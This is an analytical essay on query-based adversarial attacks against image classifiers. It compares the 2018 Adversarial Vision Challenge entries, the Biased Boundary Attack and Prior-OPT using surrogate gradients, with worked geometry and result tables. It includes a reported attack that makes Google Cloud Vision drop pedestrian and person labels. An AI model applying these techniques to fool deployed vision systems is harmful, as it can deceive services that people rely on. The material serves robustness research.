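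Rony and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05, started the length at 1, and reduced the step size $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Once the direction has settled, the length alternates between the two sides of the boundary. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the length by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so each pair of steps shrinks the perturbation by 0.25%. For a flat boundary at distance 2.236, the length first crosses the boundary at step 17, when it reaches 2.292. By step 35, the smallest adversarial perturbation found has length 2.241, within 0.25% of the true distance.

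They compared DDN with the two older minimum-norm attacks, giving all three attacks full access to the networks. The table shows median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet network (Inception v3) and on Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image (ImageNet) | Median distance, undefended ImageNet network | Median distance, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network |
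|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 41 | 0.266 | 0.958 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 21,309 | 0.398 | 0.605 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.319 | 0.588 |

DDN beat Carlini & Wagner on both networks in far less time. With 100 steps, its median distance on ImageNet was 0.323, and it took under ten minutes to attack 1,000 images, while Carlini & Wagner took more than 35 hours. DeepFool had a lower median on the undefended network but failed on 1.5% of the images. Rounding may have put DDN at a disadvantage in that comparison, because Rony and colleagues rounded its images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. At a distance of 0.32, a pixel value in these images typically changes by about a sixth of one level, and rounding removes most changes that small.

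The last column matters more for the contest because six of the team's eleven surrogates were adversarially trained. DeepFool needed perturbations 63% larger than DDN's on the adversarially trained network.

### What an error in direction costs

DDN finds a short perturbation that reaches the surrogate's decision boundary, but the target's boundary is in a different place, so the attack keeps only the perturbation's direction and measures the length again on the target. The direction will also be somewhat wrong for the target, and simple geometry shows how much this lengthens the perturbation.

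Suppose the target's boundary is flat near the image, and its nearest point is at distance $d$. Let $n$ be the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary and $u$ the unit vector the attacker follows, at an angle $\theta$ to $n$. After a distance $\lambda$ along $u$, the attacker has advanced $\lambda \cos\theta$ towards the boundary. The crossing comes when this equals $d$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{d}{\cos\theta}.$$

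If an image has just two pixel values, it can be drawn as a point, here at (0, 0), with the line $x + 2y = 5$ as the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (1, 2), at a distance of $d = \sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. A straight path from the image at an angle $\theta < 90^\circ$ to the shortest path crosses the boundary at a distance of $d\tan\theta$ from (1, 2).

| Error in direction | Distance to the boundary | Distance along the boundary to the nearest point |
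|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.24 | 0 |
| 30° | 2.58 | 1.29 |
| 60° | 4.47 | 3.87 |
| 80° | 12.88 | 12.68 |

A direction that is 30° off increases the distance by only 15%, but one that is 60° off doubles it, and one that is 80° off multiplies it by almost six. This makes it worthwhile to try 22 directions and keep the best. If most of them are 80° off and one is 60° off, choosing that one cuts the distance by about two thirds, and the only drawback of trying the others is the queries they use.

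A walk along the boundary can remove the remaining error. If a boundary attack starts from the 60° crossing at about (4.46, 0.27) and reaches (1, 2), it removes the whole excess and brings the distance back to 2.24. Halfway along, the distance is already down to 2.96, which removes about two thirds of the excess.

In two dimensions, an attacker can follow the boundary in only two directions, and one of them is right. A Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 dimensions, and a random direction there is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the attacker might want. The cosine of the angle between them averages about 0.007 in absolute value, which corresponds to an angle of 89.6°. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary. Along a typical direction from the other half, the attacker would have to travel about 310 to reach a flat boundary 2.24 away, but no two images of this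 size are more than 111 apart.

Label queries can improve on a random direction, but slowly. Shuyu Cheng, who won second place in the untargeted track, later co-wrote *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, which derives how well an attacker can estimate a gradient from labels alone. If the attacker tries $q$ random directions at right angles to each other in a space of $n$ dimensions, and learns from one query whether each is better or worse, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages about

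$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi n}}.$$

The paper applies this to the distance along a ray, but the same calculation applies to the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary. To get within 60° of that direction in 12,288 dimensions, an attacker would need about 4,800 queries, nearly five times the contest's limit. A surrogate whose gradient is 60° off provides that much information without any queries to the target model.

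The same formula suggests that the final walk could add rather little. If all 714 remaining queries went into finding the direction along the boundary, the cosine would be about 0.19. Moving as far as is useful in that direction would shorten the 60° perturbation from 4.47 to 4.41, or just over 1%. By this estimate, nearly all of the winning attack's performance came from the surrogates rather than the walk.

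Real boundaries aren't flat, however, and the contest results allow a rough check. The entry that tried only ordinary random noise reached a median distance of 11.15 within 1,000 queries. If the boundary were flat and about 1.6 away, which appears to be the winner's median, the best of 1,000 random directions should cross it at a distance of around 55. Either the nearest boundary is much closer than anyone found, or it curves inwards in many places, which I think is more likely with 199 wrong classes around each image. If it does, a blind walk can gain more than 1%, though probably still much less than a good starting direction.

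### Why adversarially trained surrogates helped

Rony and Hafemann found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better directions, and considered the choice of surrogates critical. Brendel and colleagues reproduce the team's illustration, in which the target is an adversarially trained DenseNet-161 and the surrogate is a ResNet-101. The decision boundary is much closer along the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 than along that of a normally trained one. The illustration shows only one example, so it is weak evidence for the finding.

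A larger test now supports it, at least for targets like those in the contest. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four small ImageNet networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. They attacked the surrogates with a momentum-based gradient method under an L∞ budget of 16/255, then ran the altered images through the targets without further queries. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, where lower means better transfer.

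| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Normally trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Normally trained | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The right kind of surrogate helped far more against adversarially trained targets than against normally trained ones, where the advantage was about six points. The figures are comparable only within a column, since adversarial training also lowers a network's accuracy on clean images. The percentages don't carry over to the contest, because the budget is generous and the distance is L∞, but the direction of the effect does seem to. The contest's strongest models were mostly adversarially trained, so the left-hand column is the relevant one for Rony and Hafemann.

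Attacks can transfer better from surrogates adversarially trained on only mildly perturbed images than from those trained on stronger perturbations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain this as a trade-off between how smooth the surrogate is and how closely its gradients resemble the target's. During the contest, the Petuum-CMU team had similarly found that its attacks transferred best when the surrogate balanced accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack.

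An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to settle this in advance. Rony and Hafemann kept five normally trained networks in their collection, and if those gave poor directions, the attack wasted only the queries used to test those directions.

### Failure on targeted tasks

Brendel and colleagues report that when the same procedure had to reach a particular class, it often found nothing and fell back on a training photograph of that class.

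The search along a line probably explains much of this. An untargeted search can stop at the first wrong label. A targeted search has to hit the region of one class out of 200, and the line may miss that region or cross it only briefly. If the step length doubles from 3.2 to 6.4, the search skips a target region between 4 and 5. Trying more surrogates gives the attack more chances but doesn't remove the problem.

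The fallback image, an unrelated photograph, was a valid but poor answer. If each photograph's pixel values typically differ from grey by 0.25, two unrelated photographs are about 39 apart, which is further than either is from the grey image that the organisers substituted for a failed attack. Rony and Hafemann could have started a boundary walk from the fallback image, as Brunner and Diehl did from a photograph in the same track, but a blind walk would not have got very far on the remaining queries.

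### Petuum-CMU's transfer attack

Petuum-CMU's entry used gradient-based attacks on a surrogate model rather than walking along the decision boundary. It ran projected gradient descent, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, checked which of the resulting images fooled the target, and submitted the one nearest to the original in L2 distance. As printed, the algorithm needs only three of the 1,000 queries allowed per image.

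The team focused on the surrogates. For the targeted track, it averaged the raw class scores of a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 and attacked the average, whereas Rony and Hafemann attacked their networks one at a time. A perturbation that moves the averaged scores towards the target class is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of either network, which may matter more when the attacker needs one specific class. DeepFool was developed for untargeted attacks, so the targeted entry presumably relied on the other two methods.

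The choice of attacks suited the contest's L2 score less well. Petuum-CMU ran projected gradient descent and DeepFool with the L∞ distance, and the fast gradient sign method also changes every pixel value by the same amount. For a linear surrogate, the shortest L2 path to the boundary follows the weight vector. If the weights are normally distributed, the direction given by their signs is about 37° away from that path, which makes the perturbation 25% longer in L2 by the $d/\cos\theta$ rule. The increase stays about the same if the surrogate's direction is also off, provided that the two errors are unrelated.

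If the published scores are the final standings, this mismatch could account for most of the one-third gap between Petuum-CMU's median and the untargeted winner's. Real networks aren't linear, so 25% is only a rough guide. Still, Petuum-CMU might have done noticeably better in the untargeted track if it had run DDN on the same surrogate.

### Cheng and Dong's evolutionary walk

Cheng and Dong's attack took its starting image from the organisers' adversarially trained ResNet-50 and was otherwise a boundary walk. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) developed the method for face recognition systems and describe it more fully in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*.

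The method belongs to a family called evolution strategies. It makes one altered copy of the current image, compares the two, and keeps the better one. The image has to be adversarial from the start, because random changes to a correctly classified image rarely make it adversarial, and the attack would have nothing to improve on. Each round of the contest version works as follows:

1. Move part of the way towards the original, by a fraction $\mu$ of the current distance.
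2. Draw random noise for a coarse grid of 10 by 10 points in three colours, which is 300 numbers. Enlarge it smoothly to 40 by 40 and surround it with zeros to fill the 64 by 64 picture.
3. Add the noise, then rescale the whole perturbation so that its length is what it was after the first step.
4. Query the target. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image and adjust the noise so that it favours the coordinates that earlier successful steps changed most.
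5. From time to time, increase $\mu$ if more than a fifth of recent attempts have succeeded, and reduce it if fewer have.

Each round uses a single query, and every success brings the image closer to the original by the fraction $\mu$. Dong and colleagues explain that the noise needs this pull towards the original because, in many dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to the line back to it and so hardly ever shortens the distance. They prove that without the pull, the chance of an improvement falls at least as fast as one over the square of the number of dimensions.

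The coarse grid makes a bigger difference. In 12,288 dimensions, 714 queries bring the average cosine to only 0.19, while in 300 dimensions, 300 queries bring it to 0.80. The 0.80 applies only to the part of the useful direction that a smooth pattern within the 40 by 40 block can represent, so the attack trades some precision for speed. The team assumed that smooth noise works better and that changes to the main object matter most. The contest results support the first assumption, since smooth noise also made the guessing attack much stronger. A walk on the coarse grid can make real progress within 1,000 queries, but one that draws its steps from all 12,288 dimensions probably can't.

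### What the reversal between the tracks proves

Rony and Hafemann beat Petuum-CMU in the untargeted track, where any wrong class counted, but lost to it in the targeted track, where the class was fixed. The geometry suggests that the boundary walk was a small part of Rony and Hafemann's attack in both tracks, so these results are weak evidence that such walks help untargeted attacks and harm targeted ones. In the targeted track, the attack also returned a photograph when its search found no image of the target class.

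The failures alone could have produced the reversal. The team reported only that failures were common, without giving a rate. If, hypothetically, 40% of its targeted cases had failed and ended with a distant photograph, the median over all cases would have fallen at the 83rd percentile of the successful ones, counting from the smallest perturbation. The attack could then have found smaller perturbations than Petuum-CMU's wherever it worked and still have finished behind. The true failure rate was probably below half, since otherwise the median would have been the distance to a photograph, which is unlikely to have earned third place.

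The two teams also used different numbers of surrogates, but later evidence suggests that variety matters more than number. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tested an attack that uses surrogates throughout its search, on full-size photographs with 1,000 queries. Against a ResNet-101, the mean L2 distance was 18.4 with one surrogate, 15.4 with three and 15.6 with five. Against a Swin Transformer, which has a very different design, the distance fell from 69.4 with one surrogate to 41.2 with two, but only to 37.7 with five. All of Rony and Hafemann's surrogates came from closely related families, so the last few may have added little.

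The better evidence for walking along the boundary is that Cheng and Dong finished ahead of Petuum-CMU in the untargeted track. Each team used one adversarially trained surrogate, and Petuum-CMU's was probably stronger, since the method used to train it also produced the winning defence. Cheng and Dong's median perturbation was still 23% smaller, again taking the published scores as final. Some of that difference may only reflect the walk correcting a starting image that was needlessly far from the original in L2 distance, which DDN could have avoided without any walk. To separate the two effects, someone would have to start the evolutionary walk from a DDN perturbation on Petuum-CMU's surrogate and record the distance before and after.

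## Steering a boundary attack with a surrogate's gradient

Rony and Hafemann used their surrogates only before the boundary walk began, whereas Brunner and Diehl, who took second place in the targeted track, used theirs at every step of the walk. Brunner and colleagues call their method the Biased Boundary Attack. It keeps the loop of the original Boundary Attack and mainly changes how it draws the sideways step. In the original, every sideways direction is equally likely, while the biased version favours some directions based on what the attacker already knows about photographs and other networks.

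### Noise, mask and gradient

Ordinary noise changes each pixel independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. The biased attack therefore draws its steps from Perlin noise, the smooth pattern that also improved the team's guessing attack. Most winning defences in the 2017 contest removed fine-grained noise with denoisers, median filters or random transformations, and Brunner and colleagues expected smooth perturbations to survive such filters better.

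The mask concentrates each step on the parts of the picture that still differ from the original. A targeted walk starts from a photograph of the target class, parts of which may already resemble the original, and the attack would later have to undo any change made there. At each step, the attack computes the difference $M = |x' - x|$ for every pixel value, multiplies the random step by it, and rescales the result to the step's previous length. If the current image differs from the original by 0.8 in one value and by 0.1 in another, a step that would have changed both by 0.71 now changes the first by 0.99 and the second by 0.12.

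The gradient comes from a surrogate model. The current image is already adversarial, so the attack first moves a little way towards the original, to a point that isn't adversarial, and computes the surrogate's gradient there. This gradient usually points away from the original, which is no use for a sideways step. The attack removes the part that lies along the line to the original and scales what is left to length 1. With $\eta$ for the random sideways direction and $g$ for this projected gradient, the new direction is

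$$\eta_w = (1 - w)\,\eta + w\,g.$$

At $w = 0$ the attack ignores the surrogate and draws its sideways steps as before. At $w = 1$ it always steps along the surrogate's gradient, which Brunner and colleagues equate with an iteration of projected gradient descent (PGD). They found that values of $w$ up to 0.5 generally work well, and recommend higher values for surrogates that transfer well.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, the original is at (0, 0, 0), the current image is at (0, 0, 10), and the surrogate's gradient is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The gradient's third component points directly away from the original, so the attack drops it and rescales the rest to $g = (1, 0, 0)$. If the random direction is $\eta = (0, 1, 0)$ and $w$ is 0.3, the mixture is (0.3, 0.7, 0), which is 67° from $g$. Raising $w$ to 0.5 reduces the angle to 45°.

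Those angles hold almost exactly for real photographs too, since a random direction in image space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With ordinary noise in 268,203 dimensions (a 299 by 299 colour picture), practically every candidate at $w = 0.5$ lies about 45° from the surrogate's gradient, and only the rest of the step is random. Brunner and colleagues therefore overstate the coverage when they say that the biased samples still cover the rest of the search space, only more thinly.

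### The ablation on ImageNet

Brunner and colleagues switched the three biases on and off in targeted attacks on Inception v3, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. They chose a normally trained surrogate to see whether the attack could use an off-the-shelf model. Each of 1,000 photographs had a random target class, and the attack started from the validation photograph of that class nearest to the original. Each run was allowed 15,000 queries. Of these, it usually needed fewer than ten to find the boundary between the two photographs. A run succeeded if the L2 distance from the original fell below 25.89, the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps out of 255.

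| Biases in use | Success after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | After 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 6% | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Noise | 8% | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| Mask and surrogate | 6% | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| Noise and surrogate | 8% | 32% | 50% | 60% |
| Noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 69% | 85% |

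Most of the improvement came from the noise and the mask. All three biases together raised the success rate by 52 points, from 33% to 85%. Adding the surrogate raised it by only 5 points, both for the plain attack (33% to 38%) and for an attack that already had the noise and the mask (80% to 85%). The surrogate also reduced the median number of queries until success by only about 1%, from 5,485 to 5,432. After 10,000 queries, the attack with all three biases had a success rate 3 points lower than the one without the surrogate, though a gap that small could be chance with 1,000 images.

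The noise helped even though this target had no filter for it to get past. It probably worked by leaving fewer directions to search, as Cheng and Dong's coarse grid does. The mask narrows the search further, and combining it with the noise gained 47 points, more than the sum of their separate gains (24 and 11).

A PGD transfer attack with the same surrogate succeeded on 9% of the images. It reached 7% within the first 500 queries, when the biased attack was still at 4%, and then hardly improved. Brunner and colleagues observe that a transfer either works very early or, in most cases, never. The surrogate still helped the biased attack somewhat, even though direct transfer rarely succeeded.

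Brunner and colleagues also ran two attacks that estimate gradients from labels alone. One, an early form of ray search, succeeded on 7% of the images, and the other never succeeded before 276,000 queries. These comparisons somewhat favor the Boundary Attack, because they ran the rival attacks at their recommended settings but retuned their own for short runs. They made its sideways steps five times as long as in the original code and its inward steps a fifth as long, which may be why even the unbiased version did better than in earlier papers. The tuning doesn't affect the comparison between biases.

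Success rates also don't measure how small the perturbations became. In one example, the goal was to make the network classify a picture of a bell as an ocarina. The unbiased attack reached a distance of 18.5 and the biased one 4.8, but both count as successes.

Brunner and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's Cloud Vision service. A decision-based attack can use any yes-or-no test of the output, so they didn't need to know Google's list of classes. For one photograph of a person, the test was whether the top label contained the word "bear" and no label mentioned a face, skin or a person. The altered picture passed after 346 queries, though the changes were still visible. In a street scene, the attack removed "pedestrian" and related labels from the output after 1,000 queries. Two hand-picked pictures don't show how often the attack works on the service or how much each bias contributed.

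### A larger gain in the 2018 challenge

The same surrogate term helped far more in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, where it cut the median distance from 15.1 to 9.5. This was a bigger reduction than the one from smooth noise, which had cut the distance from 20.2 to 15.1. The team set $w$ to 0.5 and left out the mask for lack of time.

Brunner and colleagues suggest that a stronger surrogate explains the difference, since one of their two contest surrogates had adversarial training and the ImageNet surrogate did not. This is plausible, but several other things also changed. The contest pictures had 12,288 pixel values instead of 268,203, and the budget was 1,000 queries instead of 15,000. The contest score was a median distance, which reflects every improvement, while the ImageNet test counted only how many runs got below a threshold. Most of the contest's top models also had some form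 of adversarial training, while Inception v3, the ImageNet target, had none.

The change in query budget alone is unlikely to explain the difference. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, adding the surrogate to the noise left success at 8%. The change of target probably matters more. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates transfer much better than normally trained ones to adversarially trained targets, but only slightly better to normally trained targets. If the same applies to steering, the contest surrogate worked well because it resembled the targets, and using an adversarially trained surrogate in the ImageNet experiment would have raised the 5-point gain only a little. Brunner and colleagues left testing better surrogates to future work.

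### A weight chosen by hand

The main objection to the Biased Boundary Attack is that the attacker has to choose $w$ in advance. The right value depends on how well the surrogate's gradient matches the target's, which the attacker can't see. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that a high $w$ makes the attack less efficient if the surrogate's gradient points in the wrong direction. They argue that a poor surrogate only slows their attack, whereas it makes a transfer attack fail completely.

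The slowdown can be severe. With a flat boundary, ordinary noise and $w = 0.5$ on a 299 by 299 picture, the random half of the step has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the useful direction. A surrogate gradient 89° from that direction has a cosine of 0.017, about nine times as large, so nearly all candidates point slightly towards the useful direction. At 91°, nearly all would point slightly away from it, and the attack would reject one candidate after another without being able to reduce $w$. In practice the effect should be smaller, because real boundaries curve and smooth noise makes the random half more useful.

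Adding the surrogate can help or hurt, even on the same image. When a photograph of a cello had to be misclassified as a black stork, the plain attack reached a distance of 47.4 after 15,000 queries, and adding only the surrogate increased it to 57.7. But when the attack already used the noise and the mask, adding the surrogate reduced the distance from 8.6 to 5.9. The attacker would have had no way to tell from the attack itself whether the surrogate would help.

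*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* includes a larger test of the surrogate term by itself. It compares the Biased Boundary Attack, with $w = 0.3$ and the noise and mask switched off, to Sign-OPT, a ray-search attack that uses no surrogate, in untargeted attacks on a vision transformer (ViT). After 2,000 queries, the mean distance was 16.2 with a ConViT surrogate (a transformer with some features of a convolutional network), 20.1 with a ResNet-50 surrogate and 25.3 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had the smallest mean distance, at 4.6, compared with 8.6 for the ConViT surrogate and 9.6 for the ResNet-50 surrogate.

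This is a hard test for the Biased Boundary Attack, since it removes the two biases that contributed most on ImageNet. Part of the late stall may also come from the attack returning to its full step length after every success, which Brunner and colleagues found to waste queries late in a run. Still, the results fit the objection. The surrogate's gradient helps at the beginning, but with a fixed weight it keeps steering the walk after it has stopped helping.

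### Ray search with a measured weight

The same paper proposes to measure on the target how useful the surrogate's gradient is, and to weight it accordingly. Its attacks are ray searches. For a direction $\theta$ from the original image, let

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : \text{the target misclassifies } x + \lambda \tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big\}$$

be the distance to the boundary. The attack tries to reduce this distance by changing $\theta$. Finding one value of $g$ takes a binary search, typically with tens of queries. Sign-OPT avoids most of that cost with the one-query test of whether a small tilt brings the boundary nearer. It repeats the test for 200 random directions, adds up the answers as plus or minus one, and treats the sum as an estimate of the gradient of $g$.

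The surrogate can supply a much better guess, but one can't differentiate a binary search. The paper gets round this with a loss that one can differentiate. Let $h(\theta, \lambda)$ be the surrogate's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, at distance $\lambda$ along $\theta$. On the surrogate's boundary this margin is zero. If tilting the direction slightly raises the margin by 0.2, and each extra unit of distance lowers it by 0.1, then the boundary has moved 2 units further away. In general, with $\hat g$ for the surrogate's own distance function,

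$$\nabla \hat g(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta, \lambda)}{\partial h / \partial \lambda} \quad \text{at } \lambda = \hat g(\theta).$$

The attack needs only the direction of this vector, so the two boundaries don't have to be equally far away. Suppose the target's boundary is the line $x + 2y = 5$, the original is at (0, 0) and the current direction is (1, 0). The boundary is then 5 away and the gradient of $g$ is (0, −10), so tilting the direction upwards brings the boundary nearer. A surrogate with the parallel boundary $x + 2y = 8$ gives (0, −16), which points in the same direction.

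The attack combines the surrogate's direction $p$ with random directions, after making them all perpendicular to one another so that no two carry the same information. Prior-Sign-OPT, one of the paper's two ways of doing this, treats $p$ like any random direction. It needs only one query per direction and gives each a weight of plus or minus one, so even a very good surrogate counts for no more than a random guess. With 200 directions and a surrogate that is exactly right, the estimate has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, with the true gradient, because each of the 199 useless directions has the same weight as the correct one.

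Prior-OPT measures before it weighs. It merges the random directions into one direction $r$ by the one-query method, then uses binary search to find how much the distance really changes along $p$ and along $r$:

$$v = \frac{g(\theta + \sigma p) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p + \frac{g(\theta + \sigma r) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,r.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a small step, and the attack moves against $v$ to shorten the distance. If a small step along $p$ changes the distance three times as much as one along $r$, $p$ gets three times the weight of $r$. If moving along $p$ makes no difference, its weight is zero. If $p$ points exactly the wrong way, its weight changes sign, and the surrogate is as useful as if $p had pointed the right way. The Biased Boundary Attack can't make these adjustments because its $w$ is fixed. With several surrogates, Prior-OPT measures each one separately.

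### How close the estimate comes to the true gradient

Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between the surrogate's direction and the true gradient of $g$, and $\gamma$ the cosine between the attack's estimate and the true gradient. For one surrogate, $q$ directions in total and $n$ pixel values, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* proves that Prior-OPT achieves

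$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \alpha^2 + \frac{1 - \alpha^2}{n - 1}\left(\frac{2(q - 2)}{\pi} + 1\right).$$

The first term is the surrogate's contribution, and the second is the part of the remainder that the random directions recover. They add up by Pythagoras's theorem because the directions are perpendicular. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the approximate average cosine with the true gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image with $q = 200$.

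| Surrogate's cosine $\alpha$ | Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.501 |
| 0.9 | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.900 |

On an image this large, 200 random directions give very little information about the gradient, so nearly any surrogate is better than none. A surrogate 84° away from the true gradient ($\alpha = 0.1$) makes Prior-OPT's estimate more than three times as accurate as Sign-OPT's, and a useless surrogate barely reduces accuracy. By the paper's approximation, Prior-OPT is more accurate than Sign-OPT when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.002 (an angle of 89.9°).

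This comparison holds the number of directions fixed, but Prior-OPT needs more queries than Sign-OPT for the same number of directions. If a binary search takes 20 queries, an estimate that takes Sign-OPT 200 queries takes Prior-OPT 239 with one surrogate and 315 with five. A surrogate that barely clears the 0.002 threshold doesn't justify the extra queries. The formula also describes the accuracy of a single step, whereas an attacker cares about the distance at the end of the run.

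The random directions are still necessary, because a surrogate's gradient by itself runs out of useful directions. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another vision transformer, an attack that followed only a ResNet-50's gradient reached a mean distance of about 51 after 2,000 queries and got no closer by 20,000, with a success rate of under 3%. Sign-OPT, which uses random directions and no surrogate, reached 13.2 and succeeded on 61.2% of the images. Prior-OPT, which uses both, reached 12.9 and 60.5%, so the surrogate's gradient added almost nothing to the random directions in this targeted setting.

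### Results on undefended networks

The gains were large in untargeted attacks. The table shows the mean L2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 for the ResNet-101 target and a ConViT for the ViT target. The Small-Query Black-Box Attack, which Park and colleagues published in 2024, also uses one surrogate, with a weight chosen from experience.

| Attack | ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | ViT, 2,000 queries | ViT, 10,000 queries |
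|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | 21.2 | 4.75 | 25.3 | 4.57 |
| Biased Boundary Attack, gradient only | 11.8 | 7.30 | 16.2 | 8.60 |
| Small-Query Black-Box Attack | 7.23 | 3.56 | 9.76 | 4.45 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 18.7 | 3.02 | 24.6 | 4.31 |
| Prior-OPT | 7.10 | 2.16 | 11.7 | 3.75 |
| Prior-OPT, starting from a PGD transfer | 3.81 | 2.11 | 6.65 | 3.51 |

Prior-OPT more than halved Sign-OPT's final distance on ResNet-101, a close relative of its surrogate. On the ViT it cut the final distance by 18%, and its lead was much bigger early on. A surrogate mainly saves queries, and an attacker who can make 10,000 queries gets fairly close without a surrogate.

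Using varied surrogates still helped after 10,000 queries. Against a Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT reached a distance of 9.90 and Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate reached 9.63, which is hardly different. Adding a ConViT reduced the distance to 4.90, and using five surrogates reduced it to 2.58.

The most encouraging result for attackers was against CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text from the internet, whereas the five surrogates had ordinary ImageNet training. An attack succeeded if the distance was below 12.27 after 10,000 queries. Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of the images, with a mean distance of 35.7. Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and on 89.8% with all five surrogates, where the mean distance was 5.7. CLIP's different training data and method clearly did not protect it here, although the test used only photographs that CLIP and all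 five surrogates classified correctly, which probably leaves out some of the pictures on which the models differ most.

### Where the measured weight falls short

The paper's results show that measuring the weight does not fully answer the objection. Against the ViT, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3, where lower is better) but behind it after 10,000 (5.20 against 4.57). So a poor surrogate still hurt the attack over a long run, despite the theorem.

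The extra queries spent on binary searches can't be the only cause, because Prior-Sign-OPT needs no extra queries per estimate and also finished behind with the same surrogate, at 4.85. Perhaps the surrogate steers the search early on to a part of the boundary that is near the image for a ResNet-50 but isn't the nearest for a ViT, and the attack then keeps refining that part. This is a guess, but it would explain why the harm shows up late.

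Results were worse for targeted attacks. On the ViT after 20,000 queries, the mean distance was 8.27 for Sign-OPT, 12.65 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates, and 7.54 for Prior-Sign-OPT with the same two. The paper suggests that when the surrogate's gradient is only weakly aligned, the binary searches use too many queries for what they gain, and the one-query method does better.

There is also reason to expect weak alignment in targeted attacks, because a direction that leads to the target class on the target model may not lead to it on the surrogate. When it doesn't, Prior-OPT uses the wrong class that the surrogate predicts slightly beyond the target model's boundary. If that fails, it uses the first wrong class it finds along the ray. The gradient may therefore point towards a class the attacker did not choose. Rony and Hafemann's search along surrogate directions had trouble with the same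 mismatch in 2018.

The advantage also depends on the distance measure and image size. Under L∞, after 10,000 queries against the ViT, Sign-OPT had a mean distance of 0.064, while Prior-OPT with two surrogates had 0.106. Both are well above the 8/255 (0.031) that robustness tests often allow. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the best attacks were Prior-Sign-OPT and the Small-Query attack. These images have only 3,072 pixel values, so an estimate from 200 random directions already has a cosine of about 0.2 with the true gradient, and a surrogate improves it less.

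### Defended networks

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* reports only untargeted attacks on defended networks. These networks had been trained with either standard adversarial training or TRADES, the method behind the winning defence in the 2018 model track. Prior-OPT with two surrogates produced the smallest perturbations on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The paper plots these results as curves, so they can't be compared as exactly as the tabulated results for undefended networks.

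The surrogates in these tests were also adversarially trained. On ImageNet, the targets and surrogates were all ResNet-50s, with training budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 under L∞, or 3 under L2. This is close to the best case for an attacker, because the attacker knows the target's architecture and the kind of defence it uses. The result agrees with the 2018 contest, where an adversarially trained surrogate also steered a boundary walk well, but it provides little evidence about how well the attack works when the attacker has to guess how the defender trained the model.

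Adversarial training can still help against such attacks, because a defended model's boundary can be further away even if a surrogate helps the attacker find it sooner. But the surrogate removes any extra safety the defender expected from a limit on queries.

### The value of a good starting point

Hybrid batch attacks, which Suya and colleagues proposed in 2020, begin with a transfer attack from the surrogate and submit the resulting images to the target. If an image fails, the attacker starts a query-based search from it and uses the target's outputs to retrain the surrogate, so that it produces better candidates for later images. The attacks are called "batch" because the attacker has many images to choose from and queries the most promising ones first. The original version searches with confidence scores, which were not available in the 2018 challenge.

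This design corrects a misleading surrogate, whereas Prior-OPT gives it less weight. Correction should help most when the attacker has many images to attack, because each image benefits from the queries made on earlier ones. A single image provides little to learn from, and the answers collected along one walk cover only a small stretch of the boundary.

The ray-search experiments strongly support the other half of the idea, starting from a transfer candidate. In these experiments, several attacks started from an image computed by PGD on the surrogate. Against ResNet-101, this cut the Biased Boundary Attack's mean distance after 2,000 queries from 11.8 to 5.5, a larger improvement than most of those gained by steering the walk better.

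When the attacks share such a start, the choice between fixed and measured weights matters less at small budgets. After 1,000 queries against GC ViT, the Small-Query attack had a mean distance of 15.7, the Biased Boundary Attack 16.0 and Prior-OPT 16.9. After 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 4.4, 7.1 and 4.0. With a query limit like the 2018 challenge's, a measured weight would have brought no benefit in this test. It helps only when enough queries remain to act on the measurements.

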